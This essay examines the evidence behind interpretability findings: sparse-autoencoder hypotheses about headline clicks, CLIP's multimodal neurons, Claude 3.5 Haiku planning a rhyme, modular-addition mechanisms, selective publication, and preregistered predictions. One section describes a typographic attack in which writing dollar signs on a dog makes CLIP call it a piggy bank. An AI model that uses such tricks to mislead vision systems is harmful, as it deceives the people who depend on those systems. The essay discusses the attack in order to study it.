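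However, Peng and colleagues drew their distinction to fit existing results. The distinction would gain more support from a new case in which an SAE found a concept that nobody had been able to name. Sheshadri and colleagues' audit did not provide one, perhaps because an SAE produces thousands of candidate concepts and is useful mainly when researchers can use a measured outcome, such as clicks, to pick out the relevant ones.

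### Headlines and clicks

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, by Movva, Peng and colleagues, reports an unexpected finding from headline tests on the website Upworthy, which used to show visitors different headlines for the same article at random and record which got more clicks. They turned each headline into a vector with a ready-made embedding model and trained a sparse autoencoder on the vectors. A regression then selected 20 features that predicted clicks, and GPT-4o described each in words, such as "mentions being surprised or shocked".

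Putting a feature into words can lose what made it predictive. Let Z be 1 when the feature is active on a headline and Ẑ be 1 when the headline fits the description. Let S be the *separation score*, the difference in average outcome between headlines that have the property and headlines that lack it. Movva and colleagues prove that, for outcomes between 0 and 1,

|S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ (1 − min{recall, precision}) / min{Pr(Ẑ = 0), Pr(Z = 0)},

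where recall and precision measure how well the description matches the feature. Suppose a feature has a separation of 0.25 and is inactive on 95% of headlines, as is its description. If recall and precision are both at least 0.85, the description must have a separation of at least 0.25 − 0.15/0.95 ≈ 0.09. If one of them is only 0.7, the guarantee disappears.

The researchers tested the 20 concepts on about 4,400 pairs of headlines they had set aside, rather than relying on this guarantee. Another language model marked the pairs for each concept, and the researchers ran a regression on the marks alone. Because they were testing 20 concepts, they counted one as significant only if its p-value was below 0.05/20 = 0.0025. If no concept was related to clicks, we would expect an average of about 0.05 concepts to pass. Of the 20 concepts, 15 passed, compared with 5 for the best of three rival methods.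 Over three datasets, the figures were 45 of 60 and 24 of 60.

This is a good use-novel test, and the number of attempts is on record. Movva and colleagues also compared their concepts with five hypotheses about the same headlines that an earlier study had generated with a language model. All 15 of the new concepts remained significant after controlling for those five. Cheaper methods found some of what the SAE found. On a dataset of congressional speeches, a standard topic model produced 10 significant hypotheses for 19 cents, while the SAE method produced 15 for $1.29.

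These findings are about headlines and the people who click on them, though, not about a model. Peng and colleagues point out that once someone has named a concept, they can label texts for it directly, without the activations. Surprise would predict clicks just as well if the embedding model encoded it quite differently. The held-out headlines also came from the same website, so they can't show whether the pattern holds elsewhere.

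The same approach can produce facts about a model when the texts are the model's own answers. For example, *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that GPT-OSS-120B presents information in tables more often than a version of Qwen3 does. This finding describes what the model writes but doesn't explain how the model comes to write it.

Kantamneni and colleagues made two unexpected findings about datasets using their own SAEs. One feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, yet it often disagreed with the labels in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not. When the researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, the majority judgment differed from 25% of the labels. Another feature separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUROC of 0.82, although it responded mostly to punctuation. The ChatGPT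 texts in the dataset were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human texts were more likely to end in a space.

Kantamneni and colleagues then found that an ordinary linear classifier on the activations could lead to both conclusions. They take this as evidence against a special role for SAEs, and it does show that the information was available without one. But they tried the classifier after they knew what was wrong with the data, and someone who had only the classifier might never have examined its errors. To measure how much the SAE helps, an evaluator would have to give the SAE to one investigator and the classifier to another, without telling either that the data was faulty.

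### A label on a piece of paper

CLIP is a vision model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) started with the images that most activated CLIP's units. One unit responded to photographs of spiders, to the comic-book hero Spider-Man and to a picture of the word "spider". OpenAI compared it to the "Halle Berry" neuron, a neuron in a human brain that responded to photographs of the actress, drawings of her and her written name. The researchers say they were surprised that so many of CLIP's categories resembled those of neurons recorded in epilepsy patients.

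If CLIP treats a word much like the thing it names, writing on an object should change how CLIP classifies the object. A unit that responded to piggy banks also responded to the string "$$$", and the researchers used this to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank by covering the dog in dollar signs. Handwritten text in real photographs also often caused misclassifications. The dog image was very unlike the pictures that suggested the unit's label, and few other accounts of CLIP would lead us to expect the mistake.

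This is strong evidence that CLIP uses writing to classify pictures, but researchers may not have needed to look at units to find this out. According to the paper's contributions note, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read. He suggested the attacks when the team discovered that it was using text to classify images, and Chelsea Voss then tested them. A person could notice that CLIP reads by showing it pictures of words, without any interpretability method.

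The units might still explain how the attack works. To test this, an investigator could add the dollar signs while holding the finance unit at the value it has for an ordinary dog. If CLIP still classified the image as a piggy bank, the dollar signs would have to act through something other than that unit.

CLIP can often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes even the neighbourhood, so OpenAI's researchers also looked for a San Francisco unit. They didn't find one, nor could they break the concept down into units for "California" and "city". They suspect that CLIP stores the information in a direction or in some more complicated form. This limits what we should infer from the Spider-Man unit, because it shows that a model can recognise something without devoting a unit to it.

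### Planning a rhyme

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model that writes one word at a time might choose the rhyme only at the end of the line, picking "rabbit" because it rhymes with "grab it" and suits a line about carrots.

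Lindsey and colleagues say they expected this kind of improvisation. Their method replaces part of the network with 30 million sparse features, much like those of an SAE, and traces which ones influenced a particular word. The replacement only approximates Haiku, so the result is a hypothesis to test on Haiku itself. For this couplet, the method pointed to features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line.

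To test the hypothesis, they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break and added a feature for "green". This changed the final word, but the same intervention at any other position had no effect. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, replacing "like a starving" with words that suited "habit". They then added the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and in 70% of cases the line ended with the word they had added.

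The hypothesis came from the tracing, and most of these results were not used to form it, so in Lakatos's terms it made empirical progress. Lindsey and colleagues had also settled the labels and groupings of features before they measured the effects of interventions. They warn that some agreement between their interventions and their traced diagrams is automatic because of how they hold earlier layers fixed, so they put most weight on what Haiku wrote.

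The 25 poems show that the features can control a line, but not that Haiku normally uses them to do so. After "There once was a bot named Claude", adding "rabbit" produced "Who loved to chat like a rabbit", which doesn't rhyme. Another line that the paper presents as a success for "rabbit" ends in "timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal more than the word. The suppression experiment on the original couplet is better evidence about what Haiku normally does, but it covers only one poem.

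A method requiring less work would have suggested planning, since older Claude models often guessed it from a short description of the behaviour. But improvisation was also an obvious possibility, and the finished couplet is what we would expect from either. Unlike a list of guesses, the interventions gave a reason to choose between them.

How often Haiku plans is less clear. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and note that their method may have missed them in the rest or that Haiku may not always plan. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports similar planning circuits in other language models. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* counts a model as planning only if one representation helps cause both the planned word and earlier words that prepare for it. For instance, it finds that a feature for "accountant" can make a model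 write "an" instead of "a". In rhyming couplets, models often identified a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead. The claim that Haiku planned this rhyme is therefore well supported, but the evidence is too mixed to conclude that language models plan their rhymes in general.

### Adding on a clock

Researchers have disagreed about how some networks work, even when the networks are small enough for them to inspect every weight. The best-known example is addition modulo a number p, where the sum starts again from zero at p, as hours do on a clock. Sharkey and colleagues remark that a person might solve this with ordinary carrying, but that a small transformer learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

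Nanda and others worked out the method in 2023. The network turns each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/p for some whole number k. It can then combine two angles with the identity

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

and its counterpart for the sine. It gives each possible answer c a score of cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is the right answer, and adds up the scores for several values of k.

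Later that year, Zhong and others showed that some networks trained on the same task use a different method. They called the first method the Clock and the new one the Pizza. A Pizza network takes the midpoint between two points on the circle. On a twelve-hour clock, 8 is at 240° and 9 is at 270°, so the midpoint lies in the direction of 255°. Doubling this gives 510°, the same direction as 150°, or 5 o'clock, and 8 + 9 is 5 on a clock. The method fails for 3 and 9 because they are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. A network can compensate by using several values of k.

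The midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so a Pizza network's scores should depend on the difference between a and b, while a Clock network's need not. This prediction separates the two accounts, but nobody had a reason to test it until there was a second account. The Clock was a genuine discovery about the networks that Nanda and others studied, but extending it to every network that can add would have been a mistake.

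A similar dispute arose over groups, which are collections of things with a rule for combining any two of them. One example is the 120 ways of reordering five objects. Chughtai and others proposed that networks represent each reordering as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander and others described a different mechanism in networks trained on the same kind of problem. It sorts the reorderings into classes, such as all those that move the first object to third place.

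In 2024 Wu, Jaburi and others offered a fuller account that draws on both. They tested it by turning it into a proof that a given network must reach at least a certain accuracy. The proof guaranteed high accuracy for fewer than half of the networks they trained, but they could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier account. Such a proof is a demanding test, because any part of the network that the explanation gets wrong or leaves out weakens the guarantee. This kind of test also seems hard to extend to a model the size of Haiku.

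### The cases nobody reports

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are "undoubtedly a biased sample". Most case histories include no such figure. Even this one measures how often the researchers felt they had learned something, not how often they were right.

Selective publication can make a method look much more reliable than it is. Suppose a method works on 20% of the questions people try it on, and researchers publish 80% of their successes and 5% of their failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, they would publish 160 successes and 40 failures, so the method would appear to work 80% of the time. If it worked on only 5% of questions, it would still appear to work about 46% of the time. We could recover the true rate only if we knew how many attempts went unpublished.

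Early in 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two papers that had found SAEs unhelpful on a practical task. They admit that their own conclusions favoured SAEs until they tried better baselines. They also show how stopping at a weak baseline could give other researchers a more exciting but misleading result. On 60 of the datasets, SAE classifiers that read every word in a text won 19.6% of the time against an ordinary classifier that read only the last word. The figure fell to 8.7% when the ordinary methods could also use every word.

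Negative results have since become much more common, and they have changed what people work on. Peng and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAEs lower priority after seeing such results. But a benchmark on chosen tasks doesn't show how often searches like those in the case histories succeed, since nobody knows how many people looked inside a model for something surprising and found nothing.

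Reporting only successes matters more for some claims than for others. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases existence proofs. Their interventions on the carrot couplet directly support the claim that Haiku planned a rhyme, even if the method revealed nothing about many other poems. An auditor who wants to use the same method on a new model needs to know how often it works, which she can't learn from a collection of its successes.

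### Predictions registered in advance

Lindsey and colleagues' statement that they expected improvisation and OpenAI's report of being surprised are both recollections. They are probably accurate, but people are not very good at remembering what they believed before they knew the answer. A prediction written down beforehand is better evidence of what a researcher expected, and if it fails, it shows that the result was unexpected.

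Several interpretability papers from 2026 include such records. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) studies sign errors in language models' mathematics. Before computing any result on the held-out data for a model, the researchers fixed the data split, the layers to test and the method for finding a direction to intervene on. They also wrote down six predictions, each with a numerical pass mark. They tested each prediction once on the held-out data, and the paper reports the misses. They took these precautions because, if you "measure enough things", something will look like steering.

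*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), which is about what goes wrong when people merge models, states how confident the researchers were in each prediction. Of its 14 original predictions, 7 held, 4 failed and 3 had mixed results. That record is more credible than 14 successes would have been, because it shows that the criteria were strict enough for predictions to fail. When the researchers changed their plan after an early experiment, they kept its original verdict and applied the new rules only to experiments they had not yet run.

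Recording findings that no prediction covered is also useful. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), which examines how researchers score automatic labels, lists its unregistered analyses. One concerns an overlap between training and test data that the researchers found by accident while copying someone else's sampling procedure. Researchers can register predictions and still report accidental discoveries like this one, provided that readers can tell them apart from the registered tests.

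*Natural Ungrokking* (2026) sorts predictions into those that passed, those that failed, and those the experiment turned out to be unable to test. The researchers also set aside three random seeds for a later replication and did not look at any results from them, which guards against findings that depend on the seed.

Failed predictions can lead to discoveries. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) says that three of its most useful results came from missing a pass mark. One concerned attribution patching, a fast way to estimate the effects of activation patching. Near the end of training, its estimates ran opposite to the measured effects. Without a pass mark, the researchers might have settled for a weaker claim and not asked why the estimates were wrong.

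These records have limits. Several of the papers have theirs in git, a system for tracking changes to files, but whoever saves a file in git can set its date, so the date is convincing only if someone else held a copy at the time. A researcher can also register predictions she is almost sure will succeed, though stating her confidence in them helps. She can also register a study and never publish it, and addressing that would require a public list of registered studies, including the unpublished ones.

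Most of the registered predictions here concern experiments the researchers were about to run themselves. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* argues more ambitiously that interpretability should identify the inputs on which a model will fail before anyone has seen it fail. The CLIP attacks came close, since the team proposed them from what it knew of the model and then tried them. In a registered version, the team would list in advance the pictures, the words to write on them and the expected wrong answers, and would then count every picture that didn't fool CLIP.
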